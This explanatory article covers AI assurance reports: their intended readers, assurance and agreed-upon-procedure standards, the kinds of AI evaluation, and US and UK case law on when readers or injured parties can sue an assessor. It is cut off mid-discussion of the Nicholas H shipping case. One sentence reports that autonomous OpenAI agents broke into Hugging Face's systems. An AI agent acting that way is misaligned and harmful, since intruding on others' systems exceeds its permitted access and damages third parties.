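# Who may rely on an AI assurance report, and how that shapes its content

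## What an assurance report is and who reads it

An AI assurance report is an outside party's written conclusion on whether an AI system, or the company that builds it, meets stated criteria, and the basis for that conclusion. The author may be an accounting firm, a testing laboratory or a research nonprofit. Customers, investors, insurers and regulators read these reports because they cannot easily check a developer's safety claims themselves. The form comes from accounting, and people who assess AI have adopted much of accountants' vocabulary and some of their method. Accountants write assurance reports on many things besides financial statements, such as a company's sustainability record or its compliance with a particular law.

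Before the writing starts, someone has to decide who will read the report, who may act on it and who could hold the author accountable for it, because those decisions change the content. For example, an author writing for five named banks can assume some expertise and include detail that would be unsafe or unintelligible on a public website.

Most of the basic terms come from *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the general standard for assurance work outside financial statements. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which publishes it, sets international standards for accountants.

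### The three parties

The standard defines an assurance engagement by its intended effect on a reader. The author gathers enough evidence to state a conclusion, and the conclusion should raise the confidence of people other than the party responsible for the thing under assessment. That gives three parties. The developer is the company whose AI system or practices are under assessment. The assessor carries out the work and signs the report. The intended users are the people or groups for whom the assessor writes. ("Auditor" is a narrower word, best kept for accountants and for people whom a law calls auditors.)

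Suppose a hospital group is deciding whether to license a diagnostic model. If the developer hires the assessor, the hospital group reads a report by someone with whom it has no contract. The hospital group could also hire the assessor itself, or the two could do so jointly. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes all three arrangements. Whoever hires the assessor agrees the scope with them and is ordinarily the report's addressee.

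The definition does not require the report to be published. ICAEW asks for at least one intended user besides the responsible party, but that user can be in the same company. For example, the board may read a report on operations that managers run. If the developer is the only user, IAASB still lets the assessor apply the standard, provided the report restricts its use to the developer.

When a report is published, the assessor no longer knows who the readers are. IAASB says the assessor may limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant interests in common. ICAEW advises assessors to take on the work only if they can picture a typical user, such as an investor, because otherwise they can't tell whether the criteria suit the reader. It also warns that people outside the engagement may misunderstand what the report is for. The assessor should therefore make clear, in both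 the contract and the report, to whom it owes a duty of care. This is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a particular person, who can claim damages if the assessor breaches it.

### Subject matter, criteria, evidence, conclusion

The subject matter is what the assessor evaluates, such as a model, a company's security practices, or a claim like "this model cannot help a novice build a weapon". Criteria are the benchmarks for judging it, and the result can depend on which ones the assessor uses. For example, a model could do well if the assessor judges resistance to misuse by the share of harmful requests the model refuses, but badly if the assessor judges it by the hours a skilled attacker needs to get past the safeguards.

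AI assessors often lack the settled criteria that accountants usually work from. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledges that technical standards for AI are still developing, which leaves it unclear what standards the systems or their assessors should meet. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the accounting software company Caseware describes a "scope negotiation" in which the vendor first works out which risks it wants to guard against, and the criteria are based on those risks. Readers who were not part of the negotiation need to know what was agreed. Where criteria serve a special purpose, such as a regulator's, the IAASB requires the assessor to warn readers that the results may not be suitable for other purposes.

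A larger quantity of evidence may not make up for poor quality. The IAASB ranks evidence from outside the company above evidence from inside it, and direct observation above asking people what happened. Records made at the time are more reliable than later recollection. By this ranking, running a test on a model gives better evidence than reading the developer's summary of the same test. If a developer will not confirm a fact in writing, the assessor takes that into account too.

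The assessor can reach a conclusion by checking a claim the developer has already made, in an attestation engagement, or by doing the measuring and reporting the outcome, in a direct engagement. The passages accompanying the conclusion matter most for readership. ICAEW's *Elements of an assurance report* (2018) advises the author to state who the report is for, who is entitled to rely on it and for what purpose, and any limits on passing it on. Accountants often put these points in a restricted-use paragraph, which states who may use the report and why.

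### Three ways a report can end

The amount of work behind a conclusion shows in its grammar. For reasonable assurance, the assessor does enough to bring the risk of a wrong conclusion down to an acceptably low level, and then commits to a positive statement:

> In our opinion, the developer followed its published safety framework, in all material respects, from January to June.

"Material" means large enough to influence a reader's decision. The assurance is still short of certainty, since the assessor tests samples and exercises judgement.

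For limited assurance the assessor does less. There may be more interviews and comparison of figures, and less testing of whether controls work. The conclusion then takes a negative form:

> Nothing in the work described above leads us to believe that the developer departed from its framework in any material respect.

A hurried reader may think the two sentences mean the same thing. But an assessor could honestly write the second after fairly little work. The IAASB allows limited assurance to range from just above an inconsequential gain in confidence to just below reasonable assurance, so it expects a limited-assurance report to describe the assessor's procedures more fully than a reasonable-assurance report.

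An agreed-upon procedures report has no overall conclusion. The client and the assessor settle a list of tests, and the assessor reports the results:

> We inspected the 40 release approvals on the attached list. Of these, 37 carried a signature dated before release and three carried none.

Under the IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the practitioner must state that the work is not an assurance engagement and that they take no position on whether the tests were the right ones. A second practitioner running the same tests should get equivalent results. Readers draw their own conclusions, which can be hard. If a report lists three missing signatures out of 40, for example, readers have to work out whether this was a clerical lapse or whether someone shipped three models without approval. The people who chose the tests may know, but other readers may not.

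In *Frontier AI Auditing*, AI researchers Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much the assessor takes on trust from the company. At the first level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the assessor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the fourth, the assessor can rule out material deception by the company. They judged the top two levels not yet feasible. The levels do not correspond to the accountants' terms, and assessors may use neither. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, stated its conclusions in ordinary words of belief and uncertainty when it reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2.

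### Reading, using, relying and suing

People often run together four things that a reader may or may not be able to do with a report.

1. Read it. Anyone with a browser may read METR's summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.2.
2. Use it for a purpose. METR (2026) wrote that its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 were not meant to verify compliance with thresholds in Anthropic's policies, so a customer who cites them as proof of compliance has gone beyond their purpose.
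3. Rely on it. An insurer that the assessor has accepted as a user may set a developer's premium on the strength of the conclusion.
4. Sue over it. The same insurer pays out on a flaw that careless testing missed, and asks a court to make the assessor bear the loss.

Reliance, in this sense, means acting on a report in a way that the author accepted, or that a court treats as the author's responsibility. An author can accept reliance expressly in a reliance letter, which extends responsibility to a named third party, usually up to a cap. In a release letter, which the third party signs before reading the report, that party agrees that the author owes it nothing.

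The four do not always coincide. The IAASB cautions that the absence of a restriction on a user does not by itself make the assessor legally responsible to that user; that depends on the circumstances and the jurisdiction. Courts apply their own tests for reliance, so a public report may have many readers, none of whom could win a claim over it.

### The kinds of AI report

| Kind of report | What the assessor does | Usual reader |
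|---|---|---|
| Model test | Runs tasks or attacks on a model, often before release | The developer, then the public |
| Review of a developer's own risk report | Checks the developer's evidence and reasoning | The developer's leadership and the public |
| Embedded assessment | Works inside the developer with access close to an employee's | The developer's leadership; the public, after redaction |
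| Agreed-upon procedures report | Carries out listed tests and reports the results | The client and others who agreed to the tests |
| Management-system certificate | Compares a company's procedures with a standard | Customers and purchasing departments |
| Audit required by law | Tests what the law specifies | The regulator, sometimes the public |

METR produced the first three kinds for one company in one week of November 2026. Its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 was a model test. METR worked without pay, using access to the model through a programming interface and some information from Anthropic. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. The summary appeared in the system card, the document that a developer publishes about a new model.

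METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR thus publicly disagreed with the company that had given it access. The review came out of an embedded assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In the model test, METR refers readers to that assessment for its broader view. Someone who read only the system card would have seen the document based on the least internal information.

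The other kinds of report come from older fields. Accountants already use agreed-upon procedures for non-financial matters such as passenger numbers and how lottery operators generate their draws, and an AI version could check whether a developer reported each incident on time. Organisations can also be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how they govern AI. The certificate covers a company's procedures, so a developer can hold one even if nobody has tested its latest model for dangerous behaviour. Accountants also expect AI work to resemble their SOC reports on service providers' controls, which come in a detailed restricted form (SOC 2) and a short public one (SOC 3). Audits can also be required by law, and the familiar example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires them for automated hiring tools.

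### How many "audits" have an outside auditor

Whether a report is called an "audit" or an "assurance report" is a poor guide to its contents. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use "audit" for a check on outcomes, usually after deployment, and "assurance" for constructive work on both process and outcomes throughout a system's life. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" in nearly the opposite sense, for a deep examination of the whole company. Supkis Cheek's firm avoids both words and writes "evaluation reports", because "assurance" is a regulated term in some places.

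Much of what researchers call AI auditing also involves no outside auditor. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on audits of how AI components and systems work together, selected from 4,259 screened after searches in November 2024. Most of these audits had no external, independent auditor, and nearly 75% took an internal approach. Developers of the system took part in 46.6% of them. Fewer than half of the documents used the term "auditor", and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. The 75% figure should be read with caution, because it appears to be everything other than the 25.9% of audits that involved outside vendors, and a vendor who helps with an audit is not necessarily independent. About two thirds of the documents were proposals, so the review is better evidence of what researchers design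 than of what companies buy.

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of leading AI systems had no more access than an ordinary user, and that developers sometimes did not name the evaluators they had used. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' written safety policies on how well they provided for external audit. It gave Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI 10% each because their policies mentioned possible outside expertise without committing to an independent audit. The UK government counted over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, but third-party firms made up a relatively small part of it.

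A few assessors, including METR, have since gained deeper access, but external investigations remain small relative to the incidents they examine. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only external investigation was carried out by three researchers over six days at OpenAI's offices.

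### Who should see the problems

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) observes another drawback of internal audits, which is that their results rarely reach outsiders. Hiring an external assessor does not always fix this, because the assessor's report may also be confidential. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else.

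Restricting who can read a report may let the assessor be blunt. The assessor can describe a weakness exactly without instructing attackers or helping competitors, and a developer that expects privacy has less reason to withhold records or dispute the wording. But the restriction may also keep problems from the people exposed to them. A hospital cannot work around a fault it has never heard of, and a developer that is the only reader of a bad finding can keep it secret and not act on it. Brundage and colleagues, who favour the split, acknowledge that outsiders working from public information can rarely tell whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

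## When a reader who loses money can sue the author

A developer that pays for a careless report has a fairly simple claim against the assessor for breach of contract, because the assessor promised in the engagement letter to do the work with reasonable skill. A customer or investor who reads the same report has no such promise to enforce. Lawyers say these readers lack "privity", the relationship between parties to the same contract.

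Writing for New York's highest court in *Credit Alliance Corp. v. Anderson Co*, Jasen (1985) traced the privity rule to an English decision of 1842. A contractor had agreed with the purchaser of a mail coach to keep it in repair. The coach collapsed and injured a man riding in it, and the judges rejected his claim because he had no contract with the contractor. One judge reasoned that if the court extended liability one step beyond the parties to the contract, it would have no reason to stop there.

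Courts later dropped the rule for defective products that injure people, so someone whom an AI system physically harms is in a different legal position from a reader who has lost money. Much of the old rule survives for careless words that cause only financial loss. A defective coach can injure only a limited number of passengers, but a client can copy a report for any number of readers, each of whom can risk any amount of money on it, and the author may never hear about it.

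### New York's near-contract rule

Later courts still quote Cardozo's (1931) statement of that fear in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*. The accountants Touche, Niven & Co. had certified a balance sheet that showed a net worth of about $1.07 million for Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent. An employee had added some $706,000 of invented sales to the ledger, and the accountants had not checked the entry against the other books. They gave Stern 32 numbered copies of the certificate. They knew Stern would show the copies to banks and other creditors, but nobody told them which ones. Ultramares, a finance company that had never lent to Stern, asked for a certified balance sheet, received one of the copies and made Stern a series of loans. Stern went bankrupt in January 1925, and a jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.

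The court agreed that a jury could find the audit careless, but it set the award aside because the accountants owed Ultramares no duty to be careful. If they had owed one, Cardozo wrote, one slip might expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He also saw that a duty to outsiders would change the work. An accountant who owed a duty to investors as well as the company might have to suspect managers of lying when they explained an odd figure, even if an accountant working only for the company might reasonably accept the same explanation.

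He distinguished a 1922 case in which the court had held public weighers liable to a buyer of beans. The seller had ordered the weight certificate, but the weighers sent a copy to the buyer, who overpaid because the weight was wrong. The purpose of the job was to inform that one buyer. The weighers also knew roughly what a mistake would cost, because they knew which beans the buyer was paying for.

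Ultramares still had a claim for fraud, and the court ordered a new trial on it. The accountants had certified, as a fact within their own knowledge, that the balance sheet matched the books. A jury could find that they had never looked at the 17 invoices behind the false entry. Cardozo reasoned that pretending to have knowledge is fraud, even if one believes the statement. An AI assessor who writes "we tested the released version" runs the same risk if nobody checked which version it was. A sincere opinion is safer, but if its grounds are flimsy, a jury may conclude that the expert never believed it.

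In 1985 Jasen turned this reasoning into a test with three conditions. The accountants must have known that the report would serve a particular purpose, known which party would rely on it for that purpose, and done something that linked them to that party and showed they understood it would rely on the report.

The court applied the test to two sets of lenders on the same day. Credit Alliance had lent to an equipment company after reading financial statements audited by Arthur Andersen, and lost several million dollars. It alleged that Andersen knew, or should have known, that the company was showing the statements to Credit Alliance. The court dismissed the claim because Credit Alliance had not alleged any dealings with Andersen, or anything in Andersen's agreement with its client that linked Andersen to Credit Alliance. The court let a bank's claim proceed in the companion case, where the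 accountants had met with the bank throughout the loan and told its staff what the borrower's inventory and unpaid invoices were worth.

A reader cannot create the link alone. In *Sec. Pac. v. Peat Marwick* (1992), a lender that claimed losses of at least $8 million had telephoned the auditors about its reliance, and the court held that the call was not enough. By the same reasoning, a customer who emails an AI assessor to say "we are relying on your report" has probably not gained a right to sue, although the assessor would be unwise to welcome that reliance in its reply. In *Sykes v RFD Third Ave. 1 Assoc., LLC* (2010), the court applied the rule beyond accountants, rejecting a claim by flat buyers against an engineering firm that had not known of them when it described the building's heating and cooling system.

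### New Jersey's wider rule and its repeal

New Jersey's highest court took the opposite view in 1983, in *Rosenblum v. Adler*. The Rosenblum family had exchanged their businesses for shares in Giant Stores, a public company audited by Touche Ross. Giant's accounts were fraudulent and the shares became worthless. The family sued the firm's partners personally as well as the firm. An earlier ruling in the dispute, *H. Rosenblum, Inc. v. Adler* (Bischoff, 1982), lists Adler and 426 other defendants.

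In *Rosenblum, Inc. v. Adler*, the court held that an auditor owes a duty to anyone who the auditor should reasonably foresee will get the financial statements from the company for a proper business purpose. The court expected the threat of claims to make auditors more thorough, and thought they could buy insurance and pass the cost on to their clients. Casazza (1985) supported the decision, arguing that an auditor's opinion mainly serves to influence outsiders, so the people it influences should have a remedy. Casazza did not think an auditor should escape liability because the client's fraud was the worse wrong, since companies employ auditors partly to detect fraud.

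The rule's weak point was its condition that readers must have received the statements from the company. Lucas (1992), rejecting the rule for California in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co*, observed that an investor who gets the report from a stockbroker or a friend is just as foreseeable as one who gets it from the company. The condition also makes the limit on the auditor's liability depend on how the company distributes the statements, which the auditor does not control. Wisconsin adopted a similar rule and Mississippi's court endorsed one, but at least four other state supreme courts considered and rejected the idea.

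New Jersey then abandoned it by statute. After lobbying by the state's accountants, *The Privity Law* (New Jersey Legislature, 1995) barred negligence claims by outsiders unless the accountant knew at the time of the engagement, or later agreed with the client, that the work would go to a specifically identified person for a specific transaction. The accountant must also have known that this person intended to rely on the work, and have directly told or shown the person that the accountant understood this. If the outsider is a bank, the acknowledgment must be in writing.

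The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Cast Art Industries, LLC v. KPMG LLP* (2012) shows how strictly judges read those conditions. KPMG agreed in November 1999 to audit Papel, a giftware company. Cast Art became interested in buying Papel the following spring, and the two companies merged in December 2000. Cast Art's bank would not lend $22 million for the deal without Papel's audited statements. Papel had been recording sales before it shipped the goods, and the merged company failed. A jury awarded $31.8 million, and interest and later rulings raised the judgment to about $38.1 million. The court overturned the judgment because KPMG had not known of the merger when it took on the audit. KPMG may have learned later that Cast Art needed the statements, but the statute required KPMG to have agreed to that use.

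An AI assessor cannot count on this protection. The statute defines "accountant" as a registered certified public accountant or an accounting firm, so it does not cover a research nonprofit or a testing laboratory. It is unclear whether a New Jersey court would apply the 1983 reasoning to them.

### The middle rule in section 552

Most US states follow some version of section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that courts may adopt. Under section 552, people who carelessly supply false information in the course of their business or profession are liable for the financial loss of a reader who justifiably relies on it. The reader must be a person, or belong to a limited group, that the supplier intends to guide or knows the client intends to guide. The loss must come from the transaction the supplier had in mind or a substantially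 similar one.

Lucas recounts the Restatement's own illustrations, which are more useful to an author than the definition:

- A client tells the auditor that it needs the report to borrow $50,000. The auditor can be liable to the lender even if the client never named it, or named one bank and borrowed from another.
- The auditor agrees to the work on the express understanding that the report will go to one named bank. It is not liable if the client shows the report to other lenders.
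- A supplier first considers selling goods to the client on credit, then buys a controlling interest in the company. The auditor is not liable for the purchase, because the risk has changed so much.
- An auditor does a routine annual audit for no particular purpose, knowing that companies commonly show such audits to lenders. It is not liable to a bank that later lends on the strength of it.

The amount and nature of the transaction matter more than the reader's name, because an auditor who knows about a $10 million investment can charge for the risk, limit it or decline the job. William Prosser, the scholar who drafted the rule, admitted that he and his advisers were not entirely satisfied with its wording and invited anyone to improve it.

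California adopted section 552 in the *Bily* case. Osborne Computer made the first mass-market portable personal computer and was selling $10 million worth a month by autumn 1982. Arthur Young gave its 1982 accounts a clean opinion, and the partner in charge delivered 100 printed sets to the company. The accounts showed a profit of $69,000, but the investors' expert said Osborne had lost more than $3 million. One of Arthur Young's senior auditors had found $1.3 million of unrecorded liabilities and recommended writing to Osborne's board about the company's weak controls, but his superiors did not. Osborne filed for bankruptcy in September 1983. The jury cleared Arthur Young of fraud and of negligent misrepresentation (making a false statement without reasonable grounds for believing it), but found the firm negligent and awarded the investors about $4.3 million.

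Lucas, writing for a majority of the California Supreme Court, reversed that award. Under the ruling, only the client may sue the auditor for careless work in general. People covered by section 552 may sue for negligent misrepresentation, so they must identify a false statement in the report and cannot just criticise how the auditor did the work. If the auditor commits fraud, anyone it could reasonably have foreseen relying on the report may sue.

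He gave three reasons. An auditor's fault is secondary to that of the managers who prepared the accounts, yet after a bankruptcy the auditor may be the only defendant with money. Investors and lenders can protect themselves by checking the figures, paying for their own audit or asking for better terms. And he had seen no data showing that wider liability produces better audits; firms might simply stop serving young industries where many companies fail. (Two of the court's seven justices dissented.)

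The second reason applies poorly to AI. Osborne's investors were venture capitalists and company insiders, and one was a director. A retailer that buys an AI system could in principle commission its own assessment, but it cannot make the developer open its records. The first reason applies better, since an AI assessor also depends on the client for much of its information and does not decide how the client will use the report.

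In a Massachusetts case, a company bought shares from the controlling shareholders of Gulf Resources & Chemical in 1991, allegedly relying on the auditors' report for 1990. The shares were worthless after Gulf's bankruptcy in 1993. Greaney applied section 552 in *B. Economic Harm*, and the buyer lost because the auditors had done the audit for Gulf's routine annual reporting. They did not have this buyer in mind or intend the audit to guide its purchase.

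### The British cases

The House of Lords made these claims possible in English law in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency asked its own bank to find out from a client's bank whether the client could pay its bills. The client's bank replied favourably but "without responsibility". The client failed and the agency lost about £17,000. The judges accepted that a person who takes on responsibility for their advice can owe a duty of care to someone with whom they have no contract. The agency still lost the case, because the client's bank had refused that responsibility in the same letter as the advice.

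For a while English courts went further. Casazza describes a 1981 decision, *JEB Fasteners v Marks Bloom*, in which the judge held that auditors owed a duty to a company that foreseeably relied on their work when it took over their client. But the buyer won nothing, because the evidence indicated it would have gone ahead with the takeover even if it had known the true figures.

*Caparo v Dickman* (1990) ended that expansion. Caparo owned some shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and bought the rest after seeing audited accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million. It alleged that Fidelity had actually lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, because the law requires a company audit so that shareholders, acting together, can supervise the directors, and Caparo had used the audit to decide on a takeover. A claimant must show that the loss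 was foreseeable, that its relationship with the author was close enough, and that imposing a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. For a written report, closeness depends largely on whether the author knew that this reader, or a small group including this reader, would probably rely on it for a particular transaction.

In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Bannerman* (2002), a Scottish judge found that knowledge of this kind might be enough even if the auditors had not intended the bank to rely on them. While doing the audit, the auditors had seen loan terms that required the borrower to send the bank its audited accounts, and they had not disclaimed responsibility to the bank. The judge let the claim go on to a hearing of the evidence without deciding whether the auditors were liable. ICAEW responded in 2003 by advising auditors to add a standard disclaimer to their reports, limiting their responsibility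 to the company and its shareholders as a body. A British author who knows about a reader and does not mention them in the report therefore risks being sued.

### When a securities filing quotes the report

US securities law lets some investors sue an author even if they have no relationship with that author. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company that offers securities to the public responsible for false or misleading statements in its registration statement, the document it files before the offering. It also holds responsible any accountant, engineer, appraiser or other professional who has agreed to be named there as the author of a report. The wording includes anyone "whose profession gives authority to a statement", which could well cover an AI assessor.

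A developer going public may state in its registration statement, with the assessor's consent, that a named assessor found its safeguards effective. A buyer of the shares who sues the assessor need not show that the assessor knew of that buyer. To defend itself, the assessor has to prove that it investigated reasonably, had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and did believe it. Lucas accepted this form of liability as predictable because the expert knows that it is addressing the public, only people who acquired the securities can claim, and the total cannot exceed the amount of the offering. That amount may still be thousands of times the assessor's fee.

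The section 11 claim exists alongside the ordinary rules. In *Westpac Banking Corp. v. Deschamps*, Kaye (1985) dismissed a lender's negligence claim because the lender lacked a link with the accountants, even though the securities statutes might make the same accountants liable to the public. For documents outside an offering, the main anti-fraud provision requires more than carelessness; Casazza cites a decision that recklessness is enough. An assessor can avoid section 11 liability by refusing consent, so the engagement letter should say that the developer may not name the assessor in an offering document without written permission.

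### One report and three readers

Suppose a developer pays an assessor $200,000 for a report on an AI agent that handles refunds for online shops. The engagement letter says that a particular retailer will use the report to decide whether to buy a one-year licence. The assessor writes that the current version resists attempts to trick it into paying false refunds, but its staff carelessly tested an older version. Three readers lose money:

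- The developer, which is the client, pays $2 million to compensate other shops.
- The retailer loses $6 million to fraudsters.
- An investor, of whom the assessor has never heard, gets the report from the developer, buys $15 million of its shares privately and loses all of it.

The losses come to $23 million, or 115 times the fee.

The developer can sue on the contract, but if the mistake happened because the developer supplied the wrong version, the assessor will raise that in its defence. The retailer has a good claim under section 552, because the assessor knew who would read the report and what they would buy. In New York the engagement letter may provide the required link between the assessor and the retailer, and a call in which the assessor took the retailer through the results would make the claim much stronger. If the assessor were an accounting firm in New Jersey, the letter alone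 would not be enough, because the firm must have acknowledged the reliance directly to the retailer. If the retailer had instead relied on the report to buy the whole developer, it would probably lose under section 552, because the assessor had accepted the risk of a licence and not of a takeover.

The investor loses nearly everywhere except under New Jersey's old rule. But the investor could win under section 552 if the developer had told the assessor at the start something like "we'll also use this to raise $15 million", even if nobody named the investor. An assessor should therefore ask how the client plans to use the report before agreeing a fee.

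| Rule | Developer (client) | Retailer named in the letter | Unknown investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Yes | Probably; direct contact helps | No |
| Section 552 | Yes | Yes, for the licence | No, unless the assessor knew of the fundraising |
| California | Yes | Yes, but only over a false statement | As under section 552 |
| New Jersey, 1983 to 1995 | Yes | Yes | Yes, having received the report from the developer |
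| New Jersey since 1995 (accountants only) | Yes | Only if the firm acknowledged the reliance directly | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Probably, unless the assessor disclaimed responsibility | No |
| Section 11 | Not as the client | Only if it buys registered securities | Not for this private purchase; yes in a public offering that names the assessor with its consent |

A "yes" in the table means only that the reader may bring the claim. They must still prove that the assessor was careless or made the false statement without reasonable grounds, and that the report caused the loss. A retailer that had already decided to buy could not prove the last point, and neither could the buyer in *JEB Fasteners*.

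### What an assessor can afford to accept

As of December 2026, no reader is publicly known to have sued an AI assessor over money lost by relying on its assessment. We can therefore only infer from the accounting cases how courts would treat such a claim. Lucas noted that lawyers, architects, engineers and title insurers face the same kind of claim, so a US court would have little reason to exempt AI assessors. Working without a fee may not protect them, since section 552 applies to information supplied in the course of a business or profession.

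It is harder to predict what a court would count as careless. Casazza explains that an accountant who follows the profession's auditing standards is generally safe. Without equally settled standards for AI, a reader will find it harder to prove that an assessor was careless, but the assessor can't be sure in advance that a court would find its work careful enough.

Insurance sets a practical limit on how much responsibility an assessor can take. If the assessor in the example has $5 million of professional liability cover, the retailer's claim alone exceeds it. Under many policies, legal fees come out of the same $5 million, and the trial in *Bily* took 13 weeks. Professional liability policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, whenever the work took place, so the assessor has to keep paying for cover for years after delivering the report. It also needs to check the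 exclusions, because some insurers have begun to exclude claims connected with AI.

Assessors therefore cap their liability. The assessor in this example might cap its liability to the developer at twice its fee, or $400,000. The retailer never agreed to that cap and may not be bound by it, so the assessor could offer the retailer a reliance letter with a separate cap of $1 million. It could also ask any investor who wants to see the report to sign a release letter first. Its accepted exposure would then be $1.4 million, well within its insurance cover. The retailer would have a clear right to claim, but could recover at most a sixth of its loss.

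Courts usually enforce caps on liability between businesses, although in the UK a cap on liability for negligence has to be reasonable. Courts generally do not let an author cap its liability for its own fraud, and insurers do not usually pay for deliberate fraud. An assessor who writes "we tested the released version" knowing that nobody checked which version was tested could lose both the cap and the insurance cover.

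## When a person harmed by an assessed system can sue the assessor

A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic model has probably never heard of the company that tested it, and did not rely on its report. The developer that released the model may have relied on it, and so may the hospital that bought the model. An investor who sues over a lost investment usually has to show that they relied on the report themselves. If courts always required this of injured people too, very few could sue an assessor.

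Courts are more willing to compensate physical harm than financial loss, but they hesitate when the defendant is an inspector, because someone else built the dangerous thing and was mainly responsible for making it safe.

### Section 324A, step by step

The main US rule is section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the same summary of the law that contains section 552 on financial loss. It covers people who provide a service to one party that protects another. Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant* lists what a claimant has to prove in California. For an assessor, the list comes to this:

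1. The assessor agreed to provide a service to someone else, for a fee or for nothing.
2. It should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect third parties.
3. It did the work carelessly.
4. The carelessness led to physical harm to a third party.
5. At least one of the following is also true: (a) the carelessness increased the risk of harm; (b) the assessor had taken over a duty that the client owed to the third party; or (c) the harm happened because the client or the third party relied on the assessor's work.

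The fifth step causes most of the difficulty. Suppose an inspector carelessly tells a landlord that a lift is sound, and the lift falls with a tenant inside. The inspector did not make the lift worse, so (a) is doubtful. Under (b), the tenant has to show that the landlord had handed over its duty to keep the lift safe, and a single inspection may not amount to a handover. The tenant's best argument is (c), if the landlord cancelled a repair because of the report. The tenant need not have known about the inspection.

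Georgia's judges had disagreed on whether an employer's reliance could support an injured worker's claim. The Supreme Court of Georgia settled the matter in *Huggins v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Company* (1980) by adopting section 324A, which it described as the majority rule.

The first step protects more defendants than it may seem to, because Kansas courts require evidence that the defendant took on an obligation to provide a service for someone's benefit, not just that it acted. A public mission isn't enough either. In *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS*, the court held that a state agency owed its duty to investigate child abuse to the public at large, though it could take on a duty to an individual by an act or an agreement. Similarly, an AI assessor whose charitable aim is to make AI safe has not, for that reason alone, promised anything to a particular patient.

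Courts have not settled how this applies to the professionals whose work is most like an assessor's. The California Court of Appeal has considered a claim against a safety consultant hired by an employer. The trial judge had ruled that the consultant owed the workers no duty, and the appeal judges noted that the state's Supreme Court had never applied the five steps to a safety consultant. In *Reeser v. NGK North American, Inc* (2011), the Pennsylvania Superior Court considered a claim against an engineering firm that had tested the chimneys of a beryllium plant in 1971 and 1982 and found emissions above the legal limit. The firm told the plant's owners but not the government or the neighbours. A resident who blamed the emissions for a lung disease sued the firm, and the trial court ruled for the firm. Unlike the lift inspector, the firm had detected the danger, so the complaint was about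 whom it had told.

### A magazine's seal of approval

In March 1966 a woman slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor in shoes she had bought that day and was badly hurt. She had seen them advertised with the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine. Its publisher, Hearst, told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were "good ones". The woman alleged that Hearst had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

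In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), the California Court of Appeal let a buyer injured by shoes that carried Hearst's Good Housekeeping seal go ahead with a claim for negligent misrepresentation. Hearst had no contract with her, but it earned money by lending its reputation to the shoes, and the seal was meant to persuade people like her to buy them. The court therefore held that Hearst had to take ordinary care in awarding the seal. Hearst argued that calling the shoes "good ones" was only an opinion, but the court rejected this because Hearst had presented itself as a disinterested expert. Hearst also argued that the seal promised only a replacement or a refund, but the court held that this promise did not limit a claim for injury.

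However, in a holding that matters to every certifier, the judges refused to hold Hearst liable for defects regardless of fault, because the seal implied at most that Hearst had examined samples and found the design and materials satisfactory. Hearst had never claimed to have checked the plaintiff's particular pair. The ruling came before any trial, so it did not establish that Hearst had been careless or that the shoes were unusually slippery.

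*Hanberry* remains good law in California, within narrow limits. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal rejected a claim over an advertised product and called *Hanberry* the only reported Californian decision of its kind. *Hanberry* did not help the claimant because *Seventeen* had carried an advertisement for the product without endorsing it. The law firm Severson & Werson describes a later case in which a buyer of poultry alleged that its certificate of humane treatment was false. The buyer could not use *Hanberry* because they had suffered no physical injury, so they had to meet the stricter test for financial loss.

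### A ship with temporary repairs

The English case had the opposite outcome, although the inspector's mistake was more obvious. In February 1986 the *Nicholas H*, carrying lead and zinc to Europe, developed cracks in her hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK), a classification society, sent a surveyor. Classification societies inspect ships and grade their condition, and an owner cannot get affordable insurance without their approval. The surveyor first recommended permanent repairs in dry dock, which would have meant unloading the cargo. The owners objected, and he accepted temporary welding instead. The ship sailed on 2 March, the welds cracked the next day, and she sank a week after sailing.

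The cargo was worth more than $6 million, but shipping law capped the shipowners' liability at about $500,000, so the cargo owners sued NKK for the rest. In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords assumed that the surveyor had been careless and that his carelessness caused the loss of the cargo. It still held, by four to one, that NKK owed the cargo owners no duty of care.

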